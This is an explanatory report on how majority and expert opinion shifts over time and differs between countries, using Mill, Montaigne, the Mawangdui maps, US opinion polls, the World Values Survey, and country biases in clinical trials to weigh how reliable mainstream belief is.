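# Whether consensus beliefs change over time and between countries, and what this shows about the reliability of mainstream opinion

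## What does it mean to ask whether mainstream opinion is reliable?

Mainstream opinion is what most people in a society accept, or what most of the people it treats as experts accept. Much of it changes within a century or two, and much also differs between countries. Whether it deserves trust is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and good reasons for belief. The question also matters in practice, because people can check only a small part of what they believe and take the rest from others.

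The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that people who distrust their own judgment usually rely on "the world", by which they mean the small part of it they know, such as their party, sect, church or social class. Someone whose "world" is a whole country or century is almost broad-minded by comparison. These people know that other countries and centuries have believed the exact reverse, but it does not trouble them. Mill thought it should, because accident decided which world they rely on. The same influences that make someone a member of the Church of England in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking (now Beijing). Relying on the opinion of a whole age does not solve the problem, because "ages are no more infallible than individuals". Every age has held opinions that later ages found false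 or even absurd, and Mill was certain that many opinions general in his own time would also be rejected.

He used this in an argument against censorship and drew no sceptical conclusion from it. He conceded that people have to act on opinions that may be wrong. He allowed them to presume an opinion true when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but not in order to stop anyone from trying. He did not say in this passage how often majorities are wrong, or about what, so a reader who accepts all of it may still not know whether to believe a doctor.

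### Terms

A *consensus belief* is a claim that a large majority of a stated group accepts at a stated time. The group has to be stated because, as Mill argues, what feels like everyone's opinion may be the opinion of one social class. No exact percentage marks a large majority, but 55 per cent is plainly too few. If surveys show support for a claim falling from 55 to 45 per cent, the majority answer has reversed, but there was never a consensus. An *expert consensus* is a consensus belief among the people trained to investigate the claim, and it can differ from public opinion.

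A group's *reliability* on a kind of question is the share of its consensus beliefs on such questions that are true. If a group has consensus answers to fifty questions about rivers, and forty-five are true, its reliability about rivers is 0.9. The idea comes from the American philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of justified belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman held that a belief is justified when a high share of the beliefs produced by the same process are true. The share need not reach 1, but it must be a good deal higher than 0.5. Goldman applied this measure to mental processes such as perception and wishful thinking, while this report applies it to groups.

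Reliability can be understood as a frequency or as a propensity. The frequency is the share of beliefs that turn out true in the actual world. The propensity also covers how the process that produced them would have done if things had been different. A village that guesses the weather correctly ten days in a row has a perfect frequency but perhaps no talent for forecasting. We can hope to count the frequency, but anyone who wants to trust the village about tomorrow needs to know its propensity, and has to infer that from the frequency.

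Finally, an *independent check* is a way of finding out whether a belief is true without relying on the group's own opinion. If everyone in a village agrees that the well is twenty metres deep, we can check this independently by measuring it with a weighted rope, but not by asking more villagers.

### Reliable about what?

A society's opinions can be reliable on one kind of question and unreliable on another. A Chinese tomb illustrates both. The man buried there, who died in 168 BC, was the son of a marquis who had served as prime minister of the kingdom of Changsha, in what is now Hunan province. His family buried him with maps painted on silk and a collection of medical writings.

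A. Gutkind Bulling, writing for the Penn Museum in 1978, compared the maps with modern ones. The larger map covers the south of Changsha and part of Nanyue, the kingdom across the border, and shows more than thirty rivers and more than fifty named settlements. Bulling found its accuracy excellent for Changsha, but the Nanyue part is out of proportion and has little detail. Bulling infers that the mapmakers had surveyed Changsha in person and had only oral reports of Nanyue. The modern maps are an independent check because their surveyors did not rely on what people in ancient Changsha believed.

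*Mawangdui Tomb Three* (Harper, 2015) describes six medical treatises found in a lacquer box in the tomb, along with pictures of therapeutic exercises. One text from the tomb lists more than 250 cures, a mixture of drugs and exorcisms, for warts, haemorrhoids, snake bites and other complaints. Incantations were ordinary medicine among the elite of the period. An incantation does nothing to snake venom. An independent check would have compared bitten patients who received an incantation with those who did not.

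The contents of a tomb are not a survey of opinion, and some of the drugs may have worked, so nobody can measure how reliable either set of beliefs was. The direction of the difference is still hard to doubt. The likely reason is that a commander who marches by a bad map reaches the wrong river and discovers the error that day, while a patient who recites a charm over a wart can easily believe it worked, since warts often go away on their own.

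The map shows that Changsha was reliable about its own geography but much less so about neighbouring Nanyue's, so its reliability depends on how broadly we define the subject. Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, uses the example of someone's belief that they are looking at a computer. The source of that belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception in good conditions, or as visual perception in good conditions at that particular place and time, and each of these may yield a different share of true beliefs. Kinds of question raise the same problem. If a kind is so narrow that it contains a single belief, its reliability is 1 or 0, depending only on whether that belief is true, while a broad enough kind groups the cure for snake bites with the fact that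 rivers run downhill.

No formula determines how broad a kind of question should be. A sensible kind includes questions on which the group had similar evidence and a similar chance of noticing its mistakes. For example, "places our surveyors have visited" is a better kind than "geography".

### Claims that can be wrong

It makes sense to ask what share of beliefs are true only if those beliefs can be true or false. Factual claims, which concern how things are, such as where a river runs, clearly can be. Moral claims concern what is right, wrong or permissible, and statements of preference concern what somebody likes.

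All three appear in what the sixteenth-century French writer Montaigne wrote in *Essays* about a people on the coast of Brazil. He makes a factual claim when he reports that they killed and ate their prisoners as an act of extreme revenge, and that Europeans who thought they did it for food were wrong. His argument that it is more barbarous to torture and roast a living man, as his own countrymen had lately done in the name of religion, than to roast and eat a dead one is a moral claim. He also describes a drink the colour of claret, which these people made from a root, drank only lukewarm, and found very pleasant once they were used to it.

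A Brazilian who says of a drink, "We like it lukewarm", and a Frenchman who says, "We do not", can both be right, because they are describing different groups of people. One of them would be wrong only if he made a broader claim. If the Frenchman insisted that nobody could enjoy the drink lukewarm, for instance, he would be making a false factual claim. Conventions are similar. The silk maps of Changsha that scholars can still read have south at the top, and most modern maps have north there, but neither mapmaker is mistaken about where south is.

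It is harder to say what reliability means for moral claims. People argue about them as they argue about facts, giving reasons and accusing one another of mistakes, as Montaigne does. But no one can check a moral claim by going out and looking. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false at all, and if they are neither, a society's moral opinions can't be reliable or unreliable. Many moral disputes also include a factual dispute. A judge who believed that one heretic could send a whole town to hell had a reason to burn heretics, and he would have lost that reason if he had stopped believing this.

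### Why two majorities may give different answers

Suppose most people in one place answer yes to a question, and most people elsewhere, or in the same place a century later, answer no. This could happen for at least four reasons, only some of which imply that anyone was wrong.

Consensus can change because better evidence arrives. Learned Europeans before Columbus did not know that a continent lay across the Atlantic, and then ships reached it. The question and its true answer had stayed the same, so the earlier opinion was false, though not necessarily foolish. Montaigne remarked that wiser men than his contemporaries had been deceived about the New World, and that he could not rule out another still to be found. A belief can be false and still be the best anyone could have formed on the available evidence, a distinction people often miss when they look back on past errors.

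Different circumstances can produce the same pattern with no error on either side. The second silk map from the tomb is a military one, which Bulling connects with the war that began when Nanyue invaded Changsha in 181 BC. Its makers wrote notes beside the names of villages, such as "35 families, all moved away" and "108 families, none back". The correct answer to how many families lived in the second village was 108 before the war and none during it. The difference in circumstances is obvious here, but it can easily go unnoticed when the question is whether a trade pays a living wage or whether children need to learn Latin.

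People may also understand the question differently. Montaigne notes that the Greeks called all other nations barbarians. He tells how King Pyrrhus, who had invaded Italy, looked over the Roman army and said that he did not know what kind of barbarians these were, but that there was nothing barbarous in the way they had drawn up their troops. Pyrrhus did not contradict himself, because he used the word first to mean foreign and then to mean uncivilized. If nine in ten Greeks had told a poll that the Romans were barbarians, and nine in ten Romans had said they were not, the two peoples might still have agreed on every fact about Rome.

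Consensus can also drift, changing for reasons unrelated to truth as people copy one another. *What You Can't Say* (Graham, 2004) traces the popularity of the name Gary to the actor Frank Cooper, who took it from a mill town in Indiana, and suggests that moral fashions spread in much the same way. Unlike first names, factual beliefs can be wrong, and copying can move a whole population from a true belief to a false one as easily as the reverse. If two populations have drifted to contradictory answers, at least one of them is wrong, and knowing that they drifted doesn't help us tell which.

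In real cases, opinion often changes for several reasons at once, and the recorded answers alone cannot separate them. Take an invented town where 80 per cent of residents said in 1960 that it was safe to walk alone at night, and 40 per cent say so now. Crime may have risen. Crime may have stayed level while better statistics revealed how much there had always been. "Safe" may once have meant safe from robbers and now mean safe from traffic and insults too. Newspapers may have started copying one another's crime stories. Only the explanation based on better statistics would show that the people of 1960 were wrong. If the cause is newspaper copying, today's residents may well be the ones who are mistaken. To find out, somebody would have to check hospital admissions, old police files and the wording of the questionnaire.

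### Who is to judge?

People who say that an earlier age or a foreign country was wrong have usually compared its opinions with their own, which are mostly those of their time and place. Montaigne wrote that people have "no other level of truth and reason" than the opinions and customs of the place where they live, and that they always find the perfect religion and the perfect government there. Judging other societies this way takes present local opinion as the standard, even though the reliability of that opinion is in question.

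Mill also relies on later opinion to judge earlier opinion. He writes that most of the leading figures in each earlier generation believed many things "now known to be erroneous", which makes present opinion the standard. His main example is Socrates, whom an Athenian court condemned to death for impiety and for corrupting the young. Mill thinks the court honestly found Socrates guilty, and his evidence that it was mistaken is the high opinion later centuries had of Socrates.

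Suppose people in 1800 had consensus answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions, and people today have the opposite answer to thirty of them. The two periods agree at a rate of 0.7, but we can't infer from this how reliable either one is. The reliability of opinion in 1800 was 0.7 if every present answer is right, but it was 1 if every answer from 1800 was right, in which case present opinion has a reliability of 0.7. Both periods may also be wrong on the seventy questions where they agree.

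When two ages give contradictory answers to the same question, one of them is wrong, unless truth itself varies from place to place, as relativists about truth hold. So Mill can conclude that ages are fallible without assuming that his own age was right, though he can't tell from the disagreement which age is wrong.

Where independent checks exist, people can test a consensus without relying on another one. Anyone who doubts the silk map can go to Hunan and look at the river. Hardly anyone will, and most people who compare the old map with a modern one are trusting today's expert consensus. Still, a visit to the river could prove the modern surveyors wrong, and the comparison did not simply favor the present, since the ancient map turned out to be fairly accurate.

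Even here, people checking a map can apply a present-day standard without noticing. The historian Cordell Yee, in *Reinterpreting Traditional Chinese Geographical Maps*, complains that scholars have treated Chinese mapmaking as progress towards modern, mathematical cartography, and have valued the maps from the tombs for looking modern. A trip to the river can settle whether it bends where the map shows a bend, but not whether a good map must be to scale.

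Mill's own answer was that human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their errors through discussion and experience. The best-founded beliefs, he argued, have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". This standard is useful because one can often find out whether a society punishes dissenters without first deciding whether they are right, but it doesn't give a numerical measure of reliability. The invitation is most useful on questions where a challenger who is right can show it, as a traveller back from Nanyue could have done with the mapmakers of Changsha.

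## How much do majority opinions change within one country?

Polling organisations have repeatedly asked new samples of the public the same questions, and some of these series in the United States cover more than sixty years. They allow a rough count, for recent decades, of how many opinions were later rejected. Mill had no way to make such a count for the ages he wrote about.

### Two large shifts

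The US consensus on marriage between Black and white people reversed within one lifetime. In 1958, 4 per cent of US adults told the polling company Gallup that they approved of such marriages. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), approval had reached 20 per cent by 1968, a year after the Supreme Court made these marriages legal nationwide. It first passed half in 1997, when it rose from 48 to 64 per cent, and it stood at 94 per cent in 2021.

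Approval also rose in the groups that had resisted the change longest. In the South it rose from 33 per cent in 1991 to 93 per cent in 2021, and among people aged 50 and over from 27 to 91 per cent. Most people in that age group in 2021 had been under 50 in 1991, so these figures don't show how much of the rise came from individuals changing their minds (active updating) and how much from younger people replacing older ones (cohort replacement).

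Approval also differed by race. In 1968, 56 per cent of non-white adults already approved of these marriages, compared with 17 per cent of white adults. Because most adults were white, the national figure mainly reflected white Americans' views.

Opinion on same-sex marriage changed faster, then partly reversed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal recognition rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 65 per cent by May 2026. Most of the fall came from Republicans, whose support dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026. Support fell six points to 67 per cent among independents and stayed at 87 per cent among Democrats.

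A six-point fall could be mostly chance. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults in May 2026, with a margin of error of four points either way, and the difference between two polls of that size can be off by nearly six points. But support has slipped a little every year since 2023, and the 18-point drop among Republicans is unlikely to be chance, even in a subsample of a few hundred. The share of all adults who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable also fell, from 71 to 62 per cent.

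Anyone who extrapolated the trend in 2022, before the reversal, would have expected near-unanimity before long. If the question has a right answer, Republicans moved towards it in one of these periods and away from it in the other, so a trend in opinion can't by itself show which answer is right.

### The whole field of questions

People cite these two series because the numbers moved so much, which makes them a poor guide to opinion in general. A better guide is the General Social Survey, which has interviewed samples of US adults since 1972, mostly face to face. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) used nearly every question the survey had asked at least four times over at least twenty years. Combining some of them produced 283 items up to 2018, of which 224 were opinions or attitudes and the rest were mostly behaviours, such as reading a newspaper.

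Hout gave a trend a political direction if self-described liberals and conservatives tended to answer the question differently. Between the earliest surveys and the latest, 51 per cent of the opinion items moved in a liberal direction and 11 per cent in a conservative one. Another 12 per cent showed no trend, and the remaining 26 per cent had no political lean. The most recently born tenth of respondents gave more liberal answers than the earliest born tenth on 62 per cent of the items, and more conservative answers on 5 per cent.

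How many items remained stable depends on how change is defined. All 283 showed statistically significant change, either between birth cohorts or within them. But some items had more than 60,000 answers, and in a sample that large even a trivial change is statistically significant.

Hout measured the size of the changes with a correlation, R, between people's answers and two dates, their year of birth and the year of the interview. An R of 0 means that the dates don't help predict an answer, and an R of 1 means that they predict it perfectly. The median R was 0.18. A yes-or-no question would have this value if 41 per cent said yes in one half of the sample and 59 per cent in the other. A change of that size turns a minority into a majority, but neither figure is a consensus. For approval of same-sex marriage, R was 0.40, which corresponds to 30 and 70 per cent. For the quarter of questions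 that changed least, it was between 0.06 and 0.13. These figures probably overstate lasting change, because R also picks up swings that later cancel out.

Several of the issues Americans argue about most ranked near the bottom of the 283 items, including abortion (237th), gun regulation (251st) and party identification (261st). Some opinions went against the general direction. The share who said that extramarital sex was always wrong rose from 69 per cent in 1976 to 84 per cent in 2018, strengthening an existing consensus. Others swung back and forth. Support for legalising marijuana was 20 per cent in 1973, 17 per cent in 1987 and 67 per cent by 2018. The share who thought the country spent too little on the military rose from 11 per cent at the end of the Vietnam War to 60 per cent in 1980, then fell again within a few years.

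Hout admits that his items are not a random sample of opinions, since the survey began in the early 1970s and covers the controversies of that time most thoroughly. Pollsters also ask about disputed matters rather than those on which nearly everyone agrees, and the survey's designers dropped several questions about race, most of which already drew quite liberal answers by 1980. Both practices leave out settled opinions, so the share of consensus beliefs that change over fifty years is probably well below the share of survey items that do.

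### Abortion: fifty years of small swings

Gallup has asked the same question about abortion since 1975, with three possible answers: that it should be legal whatever the circumstances, legal only in some of them, or never legal. The full record in Gallup (2026) includes these readings, in per cent:

| Poll | Legal under any | Legal under certain | Illegal in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1975 | 21 | 54 | 22 |
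| September 1994 | 33 | 52 | 13 |
| May 2009 | 22 | 53 | 23 |
| May 2022 | 35 | 50 | 13 |
| May 2026 | 33 | 48 | 17 |

The middle answer was the most common in every poll. Support for legality under any circumstances fell by a third after 1994, then recovered to its 1994 level by 2026. Comparing only 1975 and 2026 would suggest a slow liberal drift, even though support for that answer had no net change after 1994.

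Rainey and Jackson (2026), in *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, studied the swings in support for legal abortion in the General Social Survey. Its interviewers describe six situations, among them a pregnancy from rape, a serious defect in the baby and a family too poor for another child, and ask whether a legal abortion should be possible in each. The number of yes answers gives a score from 0 to 6. Rainey and Jackson pooled 33 surveys from 1972 to 2022 and built a statistical model to predict a person's score from age, generation and the year of the survey. When they removed one of these at a time, the share of variation the model explained fell by about 53 per cent without the survey year, about 13 per cent without age and about 7 per cent without generation.

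The year matters because opinion shifted across society as a whole. It became more conservative in the 1980s and more liberal for much of the 1990s. It turned sharply conservative around the turn of the century and has gradually become more liberal again since then, with the most liberal reading in 2022. Gallup worded its questions differently and found roughly the same pattern, which is good evidence that the swings are real.

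These differences are also small. The model's predictions, across every age, generation and year, have a standard deviation of only 0.23 on the six-point scale. Rainey and Jackson call the differences between survey years large, but they are large only compared with those between generations.

The latest rise in support for legal abortion came in May 2022, when the press published a leaked draft of *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026) reports that in Gallup's poll that month 53 per cent wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances. This was not a consensus, but it was the first majority since Gallup began tracking the measure in 1994. By May 2026 the figure had fallen to 48 per cent, with 49 per cent on the other side.

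### Other countries

Opinion on abortion can change. *Explaining Societal Shifts in Victim Blaming and Perpetrator Culpability for Sexual Violence*, a study of attitudes in Scotland, reports some results from the British Social Attitudes survey, which began in 1983. Since then, acceptance of abortion in Britain has risen by 39 per cent, of sex before marriage by 36 per cent and of homosexuality by 50 per cent, while support for traditional gender roles has fallen by 39 per cent. These figures appear to be percentage points. If so, British opinion on abortion moved about three times as far in forty years as the "any circumstances" answer moved in the United States in fifty, though the questions differ.

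Large changes in opinion are uncommon in other countries too. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* compares the first and last waves of repeated surveys in several countries, and most of the variables barely changed. This was clearest in Mexico and South Africa.

### Beliefs about facts

Most of the questions so far are about what is right or what the law should be. Pollsters have repeated fewer questions of fact, but one is whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954, Gallup found that 41 per cent of Americans thought smoking was one of the causes, 31 per cent thought it was not and 26 per cent didn't know. Most had already heard of reports linking smoking to the disease. By 1999, about nine in ten told Gallup that smoking was harmful, although the question was worded differently. The share who had smoked in the past week fell from 45 to 23 per cent over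 the same period.

Smoking caused cancer in both 1954 and 1999, so only public opinion had changed, and better evidence explains much of that change. The public was divided and unsure at first and later came to agree, so this was not one consensus replacing its opposite.

Belief in life after death is also a claim about how things are, but Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, lists it among the five items that changed least. Less than 1 per cent of the variation in answers was related to when people were born or interviewed. Researchers could follow smokers and count the cancers, but they had no comparable independent check on an afterlife. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they do show that a belief can stay stable for nearly fifty years without anyone having tested it.

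### What people think has changed

Few people look at polling series, so arguments about the fallibility of mainstream opinion often start from a general impression of how opinion used to be. Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana tested such impressions in a 2022 paper, which Mastroianni describes in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*. They asked 150 people to name topics on which American opinion had changed, then found 51 poll questions on those topics that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. In the first main study, 943 participants each saw 20 of the questions and guessed how the public had answered in the earliest and latest polls.

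The average guesses were biased on 98 per cent of the questions, whereas random errors would have cancelled out in the average. Participants overestimated the amount of change on 57 per cent of the questions and underestimated it on about 20 per cent. On another 20 per cent or so they had the direction wrong, which includes seeing a change where there was none. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, but it had fallen. Older participants, who had lived through more of the period, did no better than younger ones. A second study traced much of the error to a belief that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal, which exaggerates a real difference.

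Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed these guesses together with two other American data sets, 2,236 people in all. They argue that Mastroianni and Dana required too much precision, and that what matters is whether people know roughly which opinions changed, in which direction and by how much. The correlation between perceived and actual change was 0.71 or 0.72 in each data set. On average, 70 per cent of the participants who guessed that an opinion had changed got the direction right. Vartanova and colleagues concede that gun laws and climate are exceptions, and suggest that people see mass shootings and a warming climate and infer how opinion should have changed.

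Both results hold because they measure different things. With 943 participants, even a slightly wrong average guess will differ from the truth by a statistically significant amount, so the 98 per cent figure shows that the guesses were biased but not how badly. The correlation can miss large errors, since it would have been a perfect 1 even if everyone had guessed exactly three times the true change on every question.

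The 70 per cent is also less impressive than it looks. Among Hout's opinion items, liberal shifts outnumbered conservative ones by 51 to 11. If the questions in these studies moved in similar proportions, someone who always guessed "more liberal" would have been right about four times in five. However, most participants could to some extent tell fast changes from slow ones, which they could not have done by making the same guess every time.

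Vartanova and colleagues are right that people have more than "little idea" of what has changed. But the amount of change matters most for judging how unstable majority opinion is, and the original finding about that amount still holds. Participants were also wrong more than half the time about whether an opinion had gone from minority to majority or the reverse. Someone who feels that the majority has abandoned most of what it believed fifty years ago is probably remembering more change than there was.

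### What a poll records

Gallup's figure of 94 per cent approval is the share of a sample who said they approved when asked one particular question. The wording of a question can affect the result as much as decades of history. In January 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 60 per cent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, while Gallup's figure four months later was 48 per cent. Pew's respondents chose among four answers, two beginning with "legal" and two with "illegal". Gallup first offered the three answers in the table above, then asked the middle group whether they meant most circumstances or only a few. A person with mixed views who dislikes the word "illegal" could easily be counted on different sides in the two polls. The 12-point gap is as large as the rise in Gallup's "any circumstances" answer between 1975 and 2026. Comparisons across years therefore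 need constant wording, and a single figure is weak evidence that a majority exists.

The people who answer a survey can also change. Until 1978, the General Social Survey's interviewers did not ask Black respondents some of the questions about race, and until 2002 they interviewed only in English. The survey's response rate has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent.

Social pressure may also lead respondents to state opinions they don't privately hold, which is called preference falsification. This could explain part of the rise in approval of interracial marriage, if people who still disapproved stopped admitting it to telephone interviewers. Some people in 1958 may also have approved but not dared to say so. The poll figures alone can't show how large either group was.

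These opinion series all cover less than a century. The marriage series begins in 1958 and the General Social Survey in 1972. There were no opinion polls in Mill's London, so historians have to work out what most people there believed from what a minority of them wrote down.

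## How far do beliefs differ between countries, among the public and among experts?

Pollsters can compare countries more easily than centuries because they can ask people in many places the same question at about the same time. The World Values Survey, an international research programme, has done this since 1981. By 2022 it had completed seven rounds and interviewed 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two of them. Forty questions about values appeared in every round, including whether divorce can ever be justified and whether children should learn obedience.

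### Values

To measure how far countries differ on such a question, researchers first convert the answers to a common scale from 0 to 1. On a 1-to-10 question, for example, 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. They then average the answers within each country and calculate the standard deviation of these averages, which shows how spread out the countries are. If three countries average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in one survey round and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in a later one, the overall average stays at 0.5 but the standard deviation triples.

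By this measure, countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 values. Across all 40, the standard deviation typically grew by only about 0.004 per round, or about 0.024 over the whole period. Countries diverged far more on a few questions, nearly all about how much freedom individuals should have from the group. Variation between countries rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. Most of this increase came from rich Western countries becoming more permissive while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

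Australia and Pakistan show how far beliefs in two countries can diverge. When first surveyed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent round, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent. The average rating of how justifiable divorce is rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, and both became more accepting of homosexuality. But average acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap by half. The two converged on whether children should learn responsibility, as the share of people who thought so rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada.

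Neighbouring countries have grown more alike in their values. After allowing for differences in wealth, religion and politics, the standardised effect of geographic distance on how much two countries' values differ rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh, though the first figure rests on only 11 countries. South Korea and Singapore, for example, have values closer to each other's than to those of New Zealand or the Netherlands, which are also rich.

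The worldwide divergence has slowed. On the seven questions that changed most, variation rose until the fifth round and then levelled off. The same pattern appears in 33 countries with data for each of three decades, so changes in which countries took part are unlikely to explain it. These 33 countries moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s.

Countries whose citizens agree with one another also tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway are examples, as are China and Ghana, whose citizens agree on quite different values. This is partly arithmetic, since a country's average answer can be close to 0 or 1 only if nearly everyone there gives the same answer. Still, a person who grows up surrounded by agreement on a moral question should not assume that foreigners hold the same view.

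*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of behaviour. The rules differed between societies and had loosened over time.

### Matters of fact

These figures don't show that Australians or Pakistanis are mistaken about divorce. Countries also disagree widely about questions of fact, where a disagreement can show that someone is mistaken.

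When Pew Research Center (2020) asked people in 20 countries whether humans and other living things had evolved over time or had always existed in their present form, a median of 74 per cent chose evolution and 21 per cent the present form. Acceptance of evolution was highest in Japan (88 per cent) and Spain (87 per cent), according to Good Faith Media's *Majorities Around World Affirm Evolution; Christians Less Sure* (2020), and lowest in Malaysia (43 per cent). In the United States it was 64 per cent. Only Poland, Singapore, India, Brazil and Malaysia were lower, according to *Acceptance level of evolution in twenty countries* by NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution.

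Beliefs can differ even between neighbouring countries that share a language. Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026) reports that 39 per cent of Americans but only 20 per cent of Canadians think God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years.

As with abortion, the wording of the question affects the result. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey exposes Americans’ complicated views on evolution and religion* (2019) describes an experiment in which Pew randomly gave Americans one of two versions of a question about evolution. When a single-step question let people say that humans had evolved with God's help, 18 per cent said humans had always existed in their present form. When the question was split into two steps, nearly a third said so. Religious respondents may hear a question about evolution that doesn't mention God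 as a question about whether they believe in God. NCSE's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* reports that 80 per cent of Americans accepted evolution when asked a single-step question in 2023–24. That is 16 points above the 2020 figure, compared with a 23-point gap between the United States and Spain in 2020.

In autumn 2024, interviewers read the same ten statements to Europeans in 35 countries and asked whether each was true or false. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports the results. The table shows the percentage who gave the answer that scientists accept, for the European Union as a whole and for its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring member states.

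| Statement | Accepted answer | EU | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continents have been moving for millions of years | True | 84 | Sweden 96 | Romania 64 |
| Humans developed from earlier species of animals | True | 67 | Sweden 88 | Cyprus, Slovakia 46 |
| The earliest humans lived alongside dinosaurs | False | 68 | Sweden 91 | Bulgaria 43 |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria | False | 53 | Sweden 81 | Greece 23 |
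| A cure for cancer exists but commercial interests hide it | False | 55 | Sweden 86 | Bulgaria 25 |
| Government laboratories made viruses to control our freedom | False | 54 | Sweden 83 | Portugal 23 |

The gap between the highest and lowest countries is 32 points for the statement that continents move and about 60 for the two conspiracy theories. Both theories accuse companies and governments of deceit, so the answers probably reflect people's trust in those institutions as well as their knowledge of medicine.

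Majorities in some countries held opposite views on the main cause of climate change. In Finland, 80 per cent rejected the claim that natural cycles cause most of it, while in Türkiye 64 per cent accepted the claim, so one of these majorities is wrong.

Changes since the previous survey in 2021 are harder to trust. The share who knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses apparently fell by 31 points in Portugal, 29 in Czechia, 28 in Belgium and 21 in Ireland. So many people are unlikely to have forgotten this in three years. During the pandemic the pollsters used online questionnaires in some countries, and in all four countries listed here the method had changed completely by 2024.

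Countries rank differently on vaccine safety. In 2018 the British health charity Wellcome commissioned a survey of more than 140,000 people in about 140 countries. Hou, in *Study Finds Low Trust in Vaccines in Europe*, reports that 79 per cent worldwide agreed that vaccines were safe. According to Wellcome's *Attitudes to vaccines*, agreement was 95 per cent in South Asia and 92 per cent in Eastern Africa, but 72 per cent in Northern America and 59 per cent in Western Europe. In France one person in three disagreed, more than in any other country. Some of the difference may arise because people in some countries are more inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out.

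Later surveys show similar contrasts, though their questions differ slightly. *Vaccine confidence and potential implications for new tuberculosis vaccines* combines answers from 2023 on whether vaccines are important, safe and effective into one score, which was 98.5 per cent in Vietnam and 91.8 per cent in India. *A global survey to understand general vaccine trust* (D'Silva, Fullerton and colleagues, 2024) found that trust in COVID-19 vaccines in August 2023 ranged from 84.6 per cent in Brazil to 55 per cent in France, with India at 80.4 per cent and the United States at 63.5 per cent.

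These beliefs can also change quickly. Confidence in vaccine safety has fallen since 2015 in most of the countries that researchers in London have tracked. It fell by more than 20 points in countries including Germany, Sweden, Morocco, Tunisia and South Korea, according to Yeyati Preiss in *Vaccine Skepticism Has Risen in the U.S.—And in Many Other Countries*. Vaccination rates don't always reflect scepticism. Bulgaria, Hungary and Latvia are among the most sceptical countries in the world, yet they vaccinate over 90 per cent of children because the law requires it.

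Brazil and India were near the bottom of Pew's list on evolution but at the top of D'Silva and colleagues' list on vaccines. Sweden leads Europe in the science quiz but has had one of the steepest falls in confidence in vaccine safety. So it makes little sense to rank whole countries by how reliable their public opinion is, because reliability depends on the kind of question, as it did with the mapmakers and doctors of ancient Changsha.

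### Countries where treatments never fail

In medicine, the evidence that experts publish has varied with the country it came from, even though experts can read one another's work. *Do certain countries produce only positive results?* (Vickers, Harland and colleagues, 1998) compared clinical trials by country, using abstracts from 1966 to mid-1995 in Medline, a database of medical research. Reviewers judged each trial's result separately from its country of origin, so that the country could not influence them.

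Vickers and colleagues found 252 trials that compared acupuncture with a placebo, no treatment or some other treatment. Every trial from China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan favoured acupuncture, as did 10 of the 11 from Russia or the Soviet Union. The researchers then looked at 405 trials of other treatments. The share that found the new treatment better than the comparison was 75 per cent in England, 89 per cent in Japan, 95 per cent in Taiwan, 97 per cent in Russia or the Soviet Union and 99 per cent in China. No Chinese or Russian trial found that a treatment did not work.

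A reader can see that something is wrong here without knowing whether acupuncture works. Even if every treatment tested in a country were better than the alternative, some trials would fail, because patients also get better or worse for other reasons, and a few unlucky patients in the treated group can hide a real benefit. Researchers commonly plan a trial to have an 80 or 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. At 90 per cent, a hundred trials should produce about 90 successes, and the chance of 99 or more is about one in 3,000. That assumes every treatment works, but there would be little reason to run trials if this were known in advance. If four in five treatments work, about 72 trials in a hundred should succeed.

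A positive result from these trials carries little information, because a useless treatment would probably have received one too. In the same way, we can know that a thermometer is broken if it reads 37 degrees for every patient in a hospital, even if we don't know anyone's actual temperature. Many of the positive results may still be true, but we can't tell from this evidence which ones are false.

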